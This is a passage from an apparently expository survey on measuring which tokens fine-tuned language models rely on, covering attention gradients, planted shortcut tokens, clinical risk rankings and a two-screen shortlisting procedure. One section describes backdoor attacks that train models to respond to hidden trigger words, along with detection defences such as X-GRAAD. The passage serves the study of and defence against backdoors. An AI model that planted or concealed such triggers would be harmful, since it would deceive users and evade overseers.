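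A fourth version adds 1.4 if at least one of the two words is present. As with saturation, deleting either word alone changes nothing, but deleting both lowers the logit difference by 1.4.

*Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (2020) points out that excluding one feature at a time and examining one feature at a time have opposite weaknesses. Excluding a feature, a form of ablation, involves training a new model without it, which makes two perfectly correlated features look unimportant. Without "Steven", for example, the new model can learn to use "Spielberg" instead, and vice versa, so both words score zero even if the original model relied on only one of them. Masking each word in the original model's input would show which one it relied on. Models trained on only a single feature underrate features that work together, such as "not" and "good".

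A simulation in *Ultra-marginal Feature Importance* (2022) used two equally informative features and added a near-copy of one of them. Ablation then gave almost no importance to either the copied feature or its copy. Another method, which shuffles a feature's values among the examples, split the importance between the original and the copy.

Redundancy is also common outside simulations. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) tested models that answer questions about long documents containing text and charts, in which the same fact often appears in several places. For 41 to 56 per cent of the items, removing the region that annotators marked as the source left the answer correct, but removing every copy of the fact made it wrong. The rate for words in film reviews may differ, but reviewers also tend to state their verdict more than once.

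Testing words in pairs can expose redundancy. If $f$ is the model's output, the interaction between words $a$ and $b$ is

$$I_{ab}=f(\text{both})-f(a\text{ only})-f(b\text{ only})+f(\text{neither})$$

This is 1.4 − 1.4 − 1.4 + 0 = −1.4 for the model that needs only one of the two names, and zero for the model that adds 0.7 for each name. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (Brom, 2026) applied measures of interaction to models that choose among options described in words. The measures detected redundant evidence even when the model's provider rounded the probabilities to two decimals. However, testing every pair takes a lot of computation, because a review of 200 words has 19,900 pairs.

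### Tokens that only help the model read other tokens

A model may also use a token to correct for something that distorts other evidence. Suppose one magazine's critics praise every film more warmly than other critics do, but recommend the same share of films. The magazine's name then doesn't correlate with the verdict. A good model should still use it, because "charming" means less from these critics than from others.

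A model may need a feature that is not correlated with the outcome, which statisticians call a suppressor variable. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so a model needs a patient's age to judge whether a reading is high. In the paper's simplest mathematical case, the first feature is $X_1=Y-X_2$, where $Y$ is the outcome and the second feature, $X_2$, is a disturbance independent of $Y$. The best model adds the two features with equal weight and recovers $Y$ exactly.

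In a noisier example, only one of the two features carries a signal, but both contain noise. When the noise variances are 0.8 and 0.5 and the noise terms have a correlation of 0.8, the formula gives a weight of 0.70 to the informative feature and −0.71 to the uninformative one, so the feature unrelated to the outcome gets a slightly larger weight in magnitude.

Haufe and colleagues say that an importance measure has the "statistical association property" if every feature it marks as important is associated with the outcome. They list common methods that lack the property, including gradients, integrated gradients and standard versions of SHAP. Gradient-weighted attention isn't on the list, but the balanced reviews show that it also lacks the property, because "not" can have a high score and zero correlation with the outcome.

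Whether this is a defect depends on what the scores are for. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) argues that no feature should count as important unless it is statistically related to the outcome, because people may otherwise draw harmful conclusions. Applied to single words, this rule would exclude the magazine's name, which has no effect on any film's verdict, but it would also exclude "not", which does affect the verdict.

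A looser rule could accept words that are informative in combination with others. It would then accept "not", but also the magazine's name, which is informative once the warmth of the praise is known. Only the effect of changing the text separates the two, because inserting "not" before "good" changes what the critic concludes and changing the magazine's name does not.

### Explaining the model or the data

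The same disagreement appears in work on Shapley values. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes two versions. The interventional version measures how the prediction changes when a researcher sets one feature to a new value and leaves the others unchanged. The conditional version measures how the average prediction changes once the feature's value is known, which lets the other features vary with it as they do in the data. The two agree only if the features are independent, and words in a text rarely are.

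For the model that ignores "Spielberg", the name has an interventional value of zero but a nonzero conditional value. If the model classifies every review correctly, it predicts "positive" for 50 per cent of all reviews and 80 per cent of those that mention the name, so learning that a review mentions Spielberg raises the expected prediction by 0.30. A conditional measure can therefore assign importance to a word the model never uses, if that word tends to appear alongside words the model does use.

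*Local Additive Feature Attribution* reports that Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend the interventional version for almost all purposes, because the conditional one mixes association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer the conditional version for assessing risk. They object that interventions create combinations of features that never occur in the data, and the model's output for those combinations may mean little. The same objection applies to texts with words removed.

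*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) concludes that the choice between interventional and conditional values depends on the purpose. Interventional values are suited to explaining a particular model, while a method that spreads credit among correlated features may do better at finding the true features behind an outcome. In an experiment with gene-activity data, conditional values found more of the true features when the model used few of them, but interventional values did better with a model trained to share its weights among correlated features.

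Gradient-weighted attention is an interventional measure because it estimates the effect of changing attention in one model. It does not measure which words usually occur together, so a correlation screen would provide additional information.

### Attention rankings of clinical risk factors

Medical researchers have used attention to look for risk factors in patient records, which list codes for diagnoses, drugs and test results instead of words. In *Developing deep learning-based strategies to predict the risk of hepatocellular carcinoma*, Li, Lan and colleagues (2023) predicted the risk of the most common form of liver cancer in people with fatty liver disease. Only 272 of the 220,838 patients developed it. The researchers first trained a recurrent network called RETAIN on a larger set of records, including 8,702 cancer cases, and then fine-tuned it on the patients with fatty liver disease.

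Li and colleagues ranked the codes by averaging each code's attention score over a patient's visits and then over patients. They excluded codes that appeared in fewer than 10 patients and sorted the rest into risk factors and protective factors. High body mass index, abnormal levels of a liver enzyme and type 2 diabetes ranked near the top. Among women, scores were positive for rheumatoid arthritis and negative for kidney stones.

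RETAIN's attention scores for codes can be negative, unlike the softmax weights in a transformer. But a score's sign doesn't necessarily match the direction of its effect. A negative score lowers the predicted risk only if the vector it multiplies would otherwise raise it. In one patient who developed cancer, being a non-smoker had a positive score, although not smoking is unlikely to raise the risk of cancer.

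The averaging step doesn't use the patients' diagnoses, so the ranking describes the model, not how often people with each code get cancer. Several of the top codes are established risk factors, which suggests that the model learned something sensible. For a less familiar finding such as kidney stones, a researcher would still need to check whether the model's prediction changes without the code, whether patients with the code get cancer less often, and whether kidney stones or something related to them explains any difference.

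Li and colleagues guarded against one kind of misleading code. Doctors may record a cancer's symptoms and treatments well before they record the diagnosis, so the researchers hid the records from a period before the diagnosis, ranging from six months to four years. Hiding four years instead of six months lowered the AUC from 0.966 to 0.906. The shorter history may account for part of this drop, so the drop doesn't measure how much the model had relied on early signs.

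Kaji, Zech and colleagues (2019) encountered this problem in intensive care, in *An attention based deep learning model of clinical events*. They used data from 56,841 hospital stays to predict sepsis, heart attacks and use of the antibiotic vancomycin, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.88 for the following day. They removed variables that directly revealed the outcomes, such as vancomycin itself and the blood test that defined a heart attack, but the models then attended to other traces of doctors' decisions. In individual patients, the models gave high attention to nitroglycerin, a heart drug, on the day of a heart attack, and to other antibiotics before sepsis or vancomycin use.

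These drugs correlate with the outcomes because doctors prescribe them when they suspect or treat the illness. Nitroglycerin, for example, doesn't cause heart attacks. Kaji and colleagues warn that a model based on such variables would only reproduce doctors' own assessments. They also note that their attention weights don't show whether a variable raises or lowers the risk.

These weights are also hard to read as importance because Kaji and colleagues applied the softmax to each variable separately. Each variable's weights therefore added up to 1 over the 14 days, even if the model ignored that variable. High attention on one day means that the model gave a variable more weight on that day than on others, but it is little evidence that the variable matters more than another.

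The choice of patients also affects which inputs receive attention. Kaji and colleagues trained the heart-attack model only on people who had a heart attack during their stay. Age and earlier heart disease received little attention, which they attribute to this selection. When everyone in the data has had a heart attack, age can't distinguish those who have from those who haven't, even if it is a major risk factor in the wider population.

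Later clinical studies supplement or replace attention. *Reliable Automated Triage in Spanish Clinical Notes* (2026), which looks for signs of possible HIV infection, uses attention to measure how important a word is. To find the direction of the word's effect, it masks the word throughout a patient's notes and measures the change in the logits. In *Explainable Transformer Models for Clinical Prediction Tasks on Structured Electronic Health Records* (2026), Du, Adamek and colleagues criticise an earlier method because its attention scores didn't connect features to patients' outcomes. They use integrated gradients instead.

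*A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models* (2026) compared interpretability methods on hospital time series. It found that Chefer and colleagues' version of gradient-weighted attention was consistently the most faithful, and about 15 times faster than integrated gradients. This method would be a better way to learn which variables a model uses, but it wouldn't remove the problem that some variables reflect doctors' decisions. If a model relies on whether a patient was given nitroglycerin, a faithful method should show that.

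### When the question is about the data

Sometimes a researcher trains a classifier just to learn how two sets of texts differ. Haimes, Wenner and colleagues (2024) suspected in *Benchmark Inflation* that language models did well on the public test TruthfulQA because its questions had leaked into their training data. They wrote new questions for one category of the test and compared the models' scores on the old and new questions. The comparison was fair only if the new questions closely resembled the old ones.

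To find how old and new entries differed, Haimes and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to tell them apart, then used integrated gradients to see which tokens the classifier relied on. High scores often fell on full stops, which didn't help them decide what to rewrite, so they instead counted how often single words and pairs of neighbouring words occurred in each set.

They counted both the total occurrences of each word or pair and the number of entries containing it at least once. The distinction mattered because the answer options in an entry often repeat the same phrase. In the final version of the dataset, the classifier was right 53.7 per cent of the time, which was statistically indistinguishable from guessing.

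The scores on full stops may have been right, since BERT's vector for a full stop can contain information about the whole sentence, which the classifier could have used. The scores could also be an artefact of integrated gradients, and Haimes and colleagues don't report removing the full stops to check. Either way, they wanted to know how the two sets of texts differed, and word counts answered that directly. They used integrated gradients, so the case doesn't show that attention gradients would have picked out the same tokens.

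### Detecting a concept and changing behaviour

Drechsel and Herbold (2026), in *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection*, found a similar split inside language models. They wanted to represent a concept chosen in advance, such as grammatical gender, as a direction in the model's internal numbers. A good direction could help detect the concept in a text or change what the model writes, and they tested both uses on 15 tasks and ten models with 70 million to 9 billion parameters.

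The directions came from pairs of continuations, such as "she" and "he" in the same sentence. One method took the model's vectors, called activation values, at the position of each pronoun and averaged the differences between them. Other methods used gradients of the model's error for each pronoun, with respect to either the activation values or the parameters.

The detection score measured how well a direction distinguished the concept from neutral text and from competing concepts. For the intervention score, Drechsel and Herbold shifted the model along the direction and measured the change in the probability of the intended word. They limited the shift so that the model's general language ability barely declined. Activation values scored best on detection, and gradients scored best on intervention. Directions built from activation gradients changed behaviour about twice as much as those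 built from activation values, although this advantage largely disappeared when all layers had to be used together.

The parallel supports the general caution that a signal that reliably indicates the presence of something isn't necessarily the best guide to what changes a model's output. It doesn't show that attention gradients find the right tokens, because none of these gradients is an attention gradient and the models were general language models, not ones fine-tuned for a single outcome. Detecting a concept in a model's vectors also differs from correlating a word with an outcome in the world.

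The comparison also puts activation values at a disadvantage for intervention. The vectors for "she" and "he" differ only once the pronoun is in the text, but an intervention has to act before the model writes the pronoun. Gradients can be computed at that earlier position because the error already depends on which pronoun is correct. Drechsel and Herbold checked the effect of timing with features from sparse autoencoders, networks that break activation values into many separate features. Selecting these features at the earlier position raised their average intervention score from 0.050 to 0.075, still far below the scores of the gradient methods. Timing may therefore explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it.

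## Tests on models fine-tuned with known misleading tokens

Nobody knows in advance which words a model fine-tuned on ordinary reviews will use, so there are no known correct answers to check importance scores against. Annotators can mark the words that justify a label, but, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out, they can't say which words the model relied on. Some researchers therefore plant a misleading token in the training data and check whether it gets a high importance score.

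### How planting a token gives a known answer

In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) invented tokens that did not occur in the original data. They inserted these tokens into copies of some of the texts and labelled each copy according to its token, regardless of the text's content. The copies enlarged the training data by 20 per cent.

This makes the token correlate with the label, but the model might still not use it. Bastings and colleagues therefore tested two models on new texts whose labels depended only on the token. BERT models fine-tuned on the mixed data classified at least 99.7 per cent of these texts correctly, while models fine-tuned on the original data got 50 per cent, the same as guessing. The models fine-tuned on the mixed data must have used the token, because nothing else in the texts predicted the label.

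The second group also helps catch false alarms. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) found that importance measures can point to a misleading signal even when the model doesn't rely on it. A high score for the planted token is therefore more convincing if the same token scores low in a model that never learned to rely on it.

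Bastings and colleagues found that similar measures performed very differently. In short review sentences, ranking tokens by the length of the gradient with respect to each token's input vector put the planted token first 99 per cent of the time. Averaging the entries of the same gradient, which lets positive and negative entries cancel, did so about 40 per cent of the time, and multiplying the gradient by the input vector did so 29 per cent of the time. Integrated gradients ranged from 29 to 81 per cent, depending on the settings. LIME, which masks random sets of words and fits a linear model to the resulting predictions, reached 98 per cent.

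In a harder version of the test, the label depended on two tokens appearing together. In full IMDB reviews, gradient length found 87 per cent of the planted tokens, while LIME found at most 77 per cent. The comparison didn't include attention gradients.

### Actor names in film reviews

Eshuijs and colleagues used actors' names as misleading tokens, which are more natural than invented ones. They used software to find actors' names in IMDB reviews, kept two sentences from each review, and replaced some of the names with those of chosen actors of the same gender. In the training data for each GPT-2 model, one chosen actor (the "good" actor) appeared only in positive reviews and another (the "bad" actor) only in negative ones. They arbitrarily chose four such pairs, including Morgan Freeman and Adam Sandler.

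In the main experiment, each name appeared in 72 training reviews, about 0.3 per cent of the total. The test used about 10,000 other reviews, each tried once with its original name, once with the good actor's name and once with the bad actor's name. The table shows the percentage that the models classified correctly, averaged over the four pairs.

| True verdict | Good actor | Original name | Bad actor |
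|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 96.8 | 84.1 | 54.3 |
| Negative | 33.4 | 69.9 | 87.4 |

A name that pointed to the wrong verdict lowered accuracy by 33 points on average. Since the rest of the review stayed the same, this drop directly measures how much the models relied on the name.

A name that appears in 72 of 24,862 training reviews, all of them positive, has a correlation of only 0.05 with the verdict, because most positive reviews don't mention it. A rare token's correlation across a whole dataset is therefore a poor guide to how much it affects a prediction when it occurs.

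When each name appeared in only about 24 training reviews, adding Morgan Freeman or Cate Blanchett to negative reviews lowered accuracy by about 15 points, but adding Meryl Streep or Tom Hanks lowered it by less than one. All four names were equally correlated with the verdict, so the correlation couldn't have shown which models relied on them. With 72 training reviews per name, Streep's name had the largest effect of the four, lowering accuracy by 51 points.

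At the lower frequency, even names that matched the verdict in only 80 per cent of their training reviews reduced accuracy by 4 points when they appeared in reviews with the opposite verdict.

### Heads that settle on a label early

To find out how the name changed the prediction, Eshuijs and colleagues ran the model on the same review twice, once with the bad actor's name and once with a random name. They then copied the output of one component at a time from the second run into the first and measured how much the difference between the logits for "A" and "B" changed. A few attention heads in the last layers had by far the largest direct effect. The feedforward network in the first layer mattered mainly because it supplied information that these heads used.

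The heads get information about the label from the position of the name. Because GPT-2 processes text from left to right, that position's contribution to the prediction is fixed before the model processes the rest of the review, which is why Eshuijs and colleagues describe these heads as making premature decisions.

They turned this finding into an importance measure called head-based token attribution (HTA). It first selects the set $\mathcal H$ of heads whose output changes the logit difference by more than a chosen threshold. The score of token $i$ is then

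$$\text{HTA}_i=\sum_{(l,h)\in\mathcal H}A^{lh}_{Ti}\,\bigl(x_i^{l-1}W^{lh}_{VO}\bigr)\cdot(u_A-u_B)$$

Here $A^{lh}_{Ti}$ is the attention weight from the last position to token $i$, and $x_i^{l-1}$ is the vector at that token's position before layer $l$. The matrix $W^{lh}_{VO}$ converts that vector into what the head would pass on, and $u_A$ and $u_B$ are the vectors that produce the two logits.

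HTA is closely related to gradient-weighted attention. If a head's output went straight to the logits, each HTA term would be the attention weight multiplied by its gradient (leaving aside the normalisation steps between layers). HTA doesn't account for how later layers process a head's output. This matters less for heads near the end of the model, where the effect of the names was concentrated, than for early ones.

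Eshuijs and colleagues compared HTA with integrated gradients and LIME on two versions of 1,000 positive reviews, one with the bad actor's name and one with a random name. They measured how well the score each method gave the name distinguished the two versions. HTA and LIME had similar AUCs, and both did better than integrated gradients. HTA also left a wider gap between the two groups of scores relative to their spread, which makes it easier to choose a cut-off without already knowing which scores belong to which version. HTA needs one run of the model per review, whereas LIME needs at least a thousand.

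The comparison shows that HTA scores a planted name higher than a random name, but not whether the planted name would rank above "good" or "dull" in the same review, which a shortlist requires.

In reviews without planted names, HTA and LIME each placed 29 known sentiment words among the five highest-scoring words of a sentence, compared with 16 for integrated gradients. HTA also tends to give a higher score to the token that completes the evidence. In "4/10", it scores "10" higher than "4". Eshuijs and colleagues warn that if a model gathers the meaning of a sentence at the full stop, HTA may give the full stop a high score.

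Switching off the selected heads reduced the average harm of misleading names from 30 points to 6. Accuracy on reviews with their original names changed by less than one point. This is good evidence that the heads carried most of the effect of the planted names, though not that every token with a high HTA score matters.

### Single tokens in low-rank fine-tuning

Mateos Salles, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA Users Beware*, planted tokens in models fine-tuned with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap method that leaves the pretrained parameters unchanged. For a matrix $W$, it trains two narrow matrices, $B$ and $A$, and uses

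$$W'=W+BA$$

The rank is the number of columns in $B$ and rows in $A$. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, rank 1 means training 2,000 numbers instead of a million, and rank 64 means training 128,000.

Mateos Salles and colleagues inserted dates, country names or HTML tags into training texts with one particular label. In the clearest experiment, they added one date to every training text with that label, then to all 25,000 test reviews. The model assigned 24,686 reviews to class 0 when the date had been added to class 0 training texts, and 24,488 to class 1 when it had been added to class 1 training texts. A model trained without the dates split the reviews 14,003 to 10,997.

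One token per text was therefore enough to control nearly every prediction, but that token appeared in every training text of its class. The actor names appeared in far fewer texts and still had a large effect.

To study rank, Mateos Salles and colleagues compared accuracy on clean test reviews with accuracy on reviews containing the token that matched their label. The table shows the difference in percentage points for a model with 335 million parameters. Half of the training texts in the chosen class contained either one inserted token or enough inserted tokens to make up 10 per cent of the text's length.

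| Inserted token | One token, rank 1 | One token, rank 64 | 10 per cent, rank 1 | 10 per cent, rank 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country name | 0.7 | 3.0 | 8.3 | 3.9 |
| HTML tag | 0.7 | 2.8 | 9.9 | 4.3 |
| Date | 4.2 | 3.6 | 11.5 | 4.0 |

With one inserted token, a higher rank increased the gap for country names and HTML tags but slightly reduced it for dates. With heavy insertion, a higher rank reduced the gap for all three. Mateos Salles and colleagues conclude that extra capacity helps a model exploit a faint shortcut, but helps it learn the real task when the shortcut is heavily inserted.

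The second part of this conclusion is less certain because accuracy on clean reviews limits how large the gap can be. The inserted token always matched the correct label, so a model that already classified 96 per cent of clean reviews correctly could gain at most 4 points from it. The smaller gaps at rank 64 may therefore reflect better accuracy on clean reviews rather than less reliance on the token. Inserting the token into reviews with the opposite label, as in the actor-name study, would avoid this problem.

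Mateos Salles and colleagues also propose attention entropy as a warning sign. If $a_j$ is the share of attention on token $j$, the entropy is

$$H=-\sum_j a_j\log_2 a_j$$

Entropy is low when attention is concentrated on a few tokens. In a rank-1 model trained with one inserted date per text, a positive review with a date had an entropy of 6.63, and a negative review without one had 7.58. One suggested rule is to investigate a dataset if one class consistently has less than 95 per cent of the other's entropy.

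However, their published examples all compare the same two reviews, using one head of the smallest model, and the clean review is much longer. Length alone affects entropy, which is 7 when attention is spread evenly over 128 tokens and 8 when it is spread evenly over 256. A fairer test would compare the same review with and without the date. Even then, a fall in entropy would show only that attention had become more concentrated.

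### Combining attention and gradients to find trigger words

In a backdoor attack, an attacker trains a model to give a chosen label whenever a trigger word appears, usually a rare string such as "cf", and to behave normally otherwise. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that some attention heads in backdoored BERT models concentrate on the trigger, while clean models treat it much like other tokens.

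Das, Chen and Bhuyan (2025), in *Unmasking Backdoors*, combine this attention signal with gradients in a defence called X-GRAAD. The score of token $k$ is

$$\text{score}_k=(a_k-1)\,\frac{g_k}{\bar g}$$

where $a_k$ is the total attention the token receives from all positions, averaged over heads and layers. The average of $a_k$ within a text is always 1, because each position gives out attention that sums to 1. The other factor divides $g_k$, the length of the gradient of the predicted label's logit with respect to the token's input vector, by its average over the text. A token therefore needs both above-average attention and a large gradient to score highly. Gradient-weighted attention would use the attention gradient instead.

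X-GRAAD flags a text if its highest token score exceeds a threshold, which Das and colleagues usually set so that 5 per cent of clean texts would exceed it. It then changes one or two characters in the most suspicious tokens and runs the model again. If the trigger was among them, the model should no longer respond to it.

Das and colleagues tested three kinds of attack on three datasets, measuring how often the trigger still produced the attacker's label. For BERT, the defence reduced this attack success rate to zero in all nine combinations of attack and dataset. It was less effective for some other models, leaving the rate at 20 per cent for ALBERT in one attack on film-review sentences and 49 per cent for DeBERTa in one attack on news topics.

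They also compared the combined score with attention alone and gradients alone, using two attacks on news topics, each on three models. The combined score gave the lowest attack success rate in all six cases. This supports using both signals, but the experiment measured how well the whole defence worked, not how often each score ranked the trigger first. Gradient length alone had already found nearly all the single planted tokens in the BERT models that Bastings and colleagues tested.

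When a trigger had several words, one of them tended to stand out in the scores. For "james bond", "bond" had the highest score, and the defence reduced attack success from 83 to 2 per cent. Disrupting one word can be enough to stop an attack, but a shortlist based on these scores might omit the rest of the phrase.

An internal feature can also have a high gradient score without controlling the model's output. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), a planted trigger makes a language model continue in French. Some features in late layers can receive high scores because they help produce the French text, even though changing them doesn't control the backdoor.

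### From planted tokens to natural words

A measure that misses "cf" in a backdoored model is unlikely to be reliable for subtler words, but finding "cf" is an easy test. ONION, an older defence in Das and colleagues' comparison, removes words that are improbable according to a separate language model. It reduced attack success on BERT to between 3 and 18 per cent without using the classifier's attention or gradients. A trigger can therefore stand out without any information about what the classifier uses.

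Ordinary fine-tuning usually leaves fainter traces than the fine-tuning used to make test models. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) studied 33 models, each fine-tuned for a narrow purpose, and concluded that their biases were artificially strong compared with those from more varied training. It recommends mixing in as much unrelated data as possible when making test models. Eshuijs and colleagues saw a similar effect with actor names. When the names were rarer in training, more components were involved, and the most important head no longer distinguished planted names from random ones.

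Words in natural text also carry overlapping information. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) identified features, which were words and phrases associated with the verdict, in two sets of film reviews. On average, the odds of the associated verdict were about five times as high when a feature was present. They then edited reviews to remove a feature while preserving the verdict. None of the 13 features they could test had a significant effect on BERT's predictions, and the average change in probability was less than one percentage point. BERT could still use the remaining words, which expressed the same opinion.

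*Competency Problems* (2021) argues that biased data collection produces many modest correlations between single words and labels, and that models give these words too much weight. A model's pretraining may affect which correlations it uses. Ravuru and Srivastava fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa, a similar model, to predict whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another. Of ten misleading features in the training data, BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa on six. The one feature that neither model used had an odds ratio of 10.

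## Combining an importance screen with a correlation screen

The feature with an odds ratio of 10 would easily pass a correlation screen, although neither BERT nor RoBERTa used it. The word "not" would pass an importance screen even in reviews where it has no correlation with the verdict. A researcher who can run only a dozen experiments can shorten the list of candidate tokens by keeping those that pass both screens.

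Searches found no published study that pairs attention gradients with outcome correlation in exactly this way. The evidence for the procedure comes from tests of its separate steps and from similar methods that use other importance measures.

### The procedure

Suppose a newspaper has 40,000 headlines, each labelled "popular" if its click rate was above the median, and wants to know which words are worth testing in new headlines. The procedure has eight steps:

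1. Split the headlines at random into 24,000 for training, 6,000 for checking the model and 10,000 in reserve. Put all headlines for the same article in the same part.
2. Fine-tune a model on the training headlines.
3. Measure its accuracy on the 6,000 headlines set aside for this, and stop if it does no better than guessing.
4. Calculate gradient-weighted attention for every token in the reserved headlines, without looking at their labels.
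5. Average each token's scores over the headlines that contain it, and drop tokens that occur in fewer than, say, 50.
6. Keep the tokens with the highest averages, for example the top 200.
7. Correlate the presence of each remaining token with popularity in the reserved headlines, correcting for the number of tests.
8. Group tokens with similar meanings into hypotheses.

Steps 4 and 7 can both use the reserved headlines because the gradient calculation doesn't need labels. The calculation has to start from the same output for every headline, such as the difference between the logits for "popular" and "unpopular". Barkan and colleagues started from the logit of the correct label, which here would let the reserved labels influence which tokens are kept.

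Step 5 involves choosing between average and total scores. A word with an average score of 0.40 in 60 headlines has a total of 24, while "the", with an average of 0.01 in 9,000 headlines, has a total of 90. Totals therefore favour common words, whereas averages favour rare words with a strong effect, which usually make better hypotheses. *Reliable Automated Triage in Spanish Clinical Notes* takes the square root of a word's importance within each patient's notes to limit the effect of extreme values, and gives extra weight to words consistently important across patients.

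Small filtering decisions can remove important words. *Multimodal Prediction of Renal Tumor Malignancy From Radiology Reports* (2026) used integrated gradients to find the words behind predictions that a kidney tumour was malignant. The researchers averaged the scores of word pieces, kept the 15 highest-scoring words in each report and divided each word's total score by its number of appearances. They also dropped words of one or two letters, which removes "no", even though "mass" and "no mass" mean opposite things.

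The minimum count is needed because a word that occurs three times can have a high average by accident. Wang and colleagues used a gradual penalty instead of a cut-off. If $I_t$ is the average attention score of token $t$ after normalisation and $c_t$ is its number of occurrences, the adjusted score is

$$\hat I_t=\log I_t-\frac{\lambda}{\log(1+c_t)}$$

With natural logarithms and $\lambda=4$, a token that occurs once needs about 116 times the score of a token that occurs 50 times to rank equally. With $\lambda=10$, it needs more than 100,000 times the score. The top 50 tokens at these two settings had only 56 per cent in common, so a researcher should fix settings such as $\lambda$ before looking at the reserved labels.

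### How many tokens pass by chance

Suppose 5,000 tokens occur often enough to test and none of them has a real connection with clicks. About 250 of them will pass a test at the 5 per cent level by chance. If the importance screen first cuts the list to 200, only about 10 will.

In practice, some tokens correlate with the outcome. Suppose 100 of the 5,000 tokens do, and the correlation test detects 80 per cent of the correlated tokens it is applied to. Suppose also that a good importance screen keeps 200 tokens, including 60 of the correlated ones. The table compares using this screen before the correlation test with testing all 5,000 tokens and with using a screen that works no better than a random draw.

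| Tokens tested | Real correlations that pass | Chance correlations that pass |
|---|---|---|
| All 5,000 | 80 | 245 |
| 200 from a good importance screen | 48 | 7 |
| 200 from an uninformative importance screen | 3 | 10 |

The good screen reduces the share of findings due to chance from 75 to 13 per cent, but it misses 32 real correlations that testing every token would have found. An uninformative screen misses nearly all the real correlations, and most of its shortlist is still due to chance.

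False-discovery control limits the share of chance findings directly. The usual method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest $k$ for which

$$p_{(k)}\le\frac{k}{m}\,q$$

where $q$ is the share of false findings that the researcher will tolerate. The tokens with the $k$ smallest p-values pass. If $q$ is 10 per cent and 200 tokens are tested, the 40th smallest p-value has to be at most 0.02. With 5,000 tokens, it has to be at most 0.0008. In 10,000 headlines, these limits correspond to correlations of about 0.023 and 0.034, so the importance screen also makes weaker correlations detectable.

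The guarantee assumes that the tests are independent or positively related, but words in the same headline often aren't independent. A simple check is to shuffle the reserved labels many times, repeat the whole test each time and count how many tokens pass. Shuffling preserves the relations between words but removes any connection between words and clicks.

### Why the test needs new labels

These calculations hold only if the labels used in the correlation test did not influence which tokens passed the importance screen, so they do not hold if the training headlines are reused.

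Suppose "Tuesday" appears in 100 training headlines and 62 of them happen to be popular. The p-value for this correlation is about 0.02. Fine-tuning may teach the model to treat "Tuesday" as a sign of popularity, which gives the word a high importance score. Testing the correlation in the same headlines then produces the same p-value, even though only about half of new headlines with "Tuesday" should be popular.

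In the worst case, the 200 most important tokens all come from the 250 that correlate with clicks by chance in the training data, and all 200 would pass the test instead of about 10. False-discovery control over 200 tests can't fix this, because it doesn't account for the 4,800 tokens that the importance screen removed using the same labels. A researcher with no other data can correct for all 5,000 tokens, for example by requiring a p-value below 0.05/5,000, or 0.00001.

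Cross-validation uses a small dataset more efficiently. The researcher divides it into five parts, fine-tunes on four and scores the tokens in the fifth, then repeats this for each part. However, averaging the importance scores over all five models before testing brings the problem back, because each part's labels helped to train four of the models. The researcher has to select tokens and test their correlation separately within each part, and can combine the results afterwards.

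### Which screen comes first

In practice, the order of the two screens affects how strict each cut-off is. Taking the top 200 of 5,000 tokens is much more selective than taking the top 200 of the 325 that passed a correlation test, and the correlation test is stricter when it covers more tokens. If both cut-offs were fixed, the order would make no difference, because a token would have to pass both.

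Running the importance screen last can also undo false-discovery control. Suppose a correlation test with a 10 per cent false-discovery rate passes 100 tokens, about 10 of them by chance. If the importance screen then keeps 20 tokens, those might include all 10 chance findings, making half the shortlist false.

In balanced reviews, running the correlation screen first drops "not" from the candidate tokens before anyone has seen that the model depends on it. Running the importance screen first at least keeps "not" on the intermediate list. A researcher can then set aside the important tokens that fail the correlation test and look at the phrases they occur in. A list of 200 tokens has 19,900 possible pairs, compared with about 12.5 million for 5,000 tokens. If every pair on the shorter list were common enough to test, about 995 would still pass a 5 per cent test by chance, so pairs need false-discovery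 control too.

An importance screen removes correlated tokens that have little effect on the model's prediction, such as "Spielberg" when the rest of the review is enough to determine the sentiment. Some of those tokens could be real causes of the label, for example when the model uses only one of two words that usually appear together.

Correlation tests need much less computation than importance scores, but using them first to shorten the vocabulary saves little, because gradient-weighted attention scores all the tokens in a text at once. Starting with correlation tests would make more sense if the importance scores came from removing each word in turn.

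### From words to hypotheses

A shortlist might contain "secret", "hidden" and "revealed". Testing each word in a separate experiment would be wasteful if all three reflect the same hypothesis, that readers click on headlines that promise concealed information.

Grouping also helps the correlation test. Suppose each of the three words appears in 100 of the 10,000 reserved headlines, no headline contains more than one of them, and 58 of each word's headlines are popular. The p-value for each word is about 0.11. Together the words appear in 300 headlines, 174 of them popular, so testing whether a headline contains any of the three gives a p-value of about 0.005. The researcher has to form the groups before looking at the reserved labels, because otherwise they could group whichever words happened to correlate.

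Software can suggest groups by comparing word vectors. Ordinary word vectors often place opposites such as "good" and "bad" close together because they occur in similar sentences, so Wang and colleagues used vectors designed for finding synonyms, along with the databases WordNet and DBpedia. But in one of their examples, a review of a kitchen product, replacing "bread" with "loaf" changed the model's prediction from negative to positive. The model evidently didn't treat the two words as equivalent, so its reliance on "bread" is poor evidence for a hypothesis about bread in general.

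### Importance combined with word-label statistics

The closest published method comes from Du, Manjunatha and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Interpreting and Mitigating Shortcut Learning Behavior of NLU Models*. They combined integrated gradients with local mutual information, a statistic that measures how strongly a word $w$ goes with a label $y$:

$$\text{LMI}(w,y)=p(w,y)\,\log\frac{p(y\mid w)}{p(y)}$$

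The first factor gives common words an advantage. Consider a collection of 200,000 tokens, half of them from positive reviews and half from negative ones. A name that occurs 100 times, 80 of them in positive reviews, scores about 0.0002. A word such as "and" that occurs 6,000 times, 52.5 per cent of them in positive reviews, scores about 0.0008, so it ranks higher despite its much weaker association with positive reviews.

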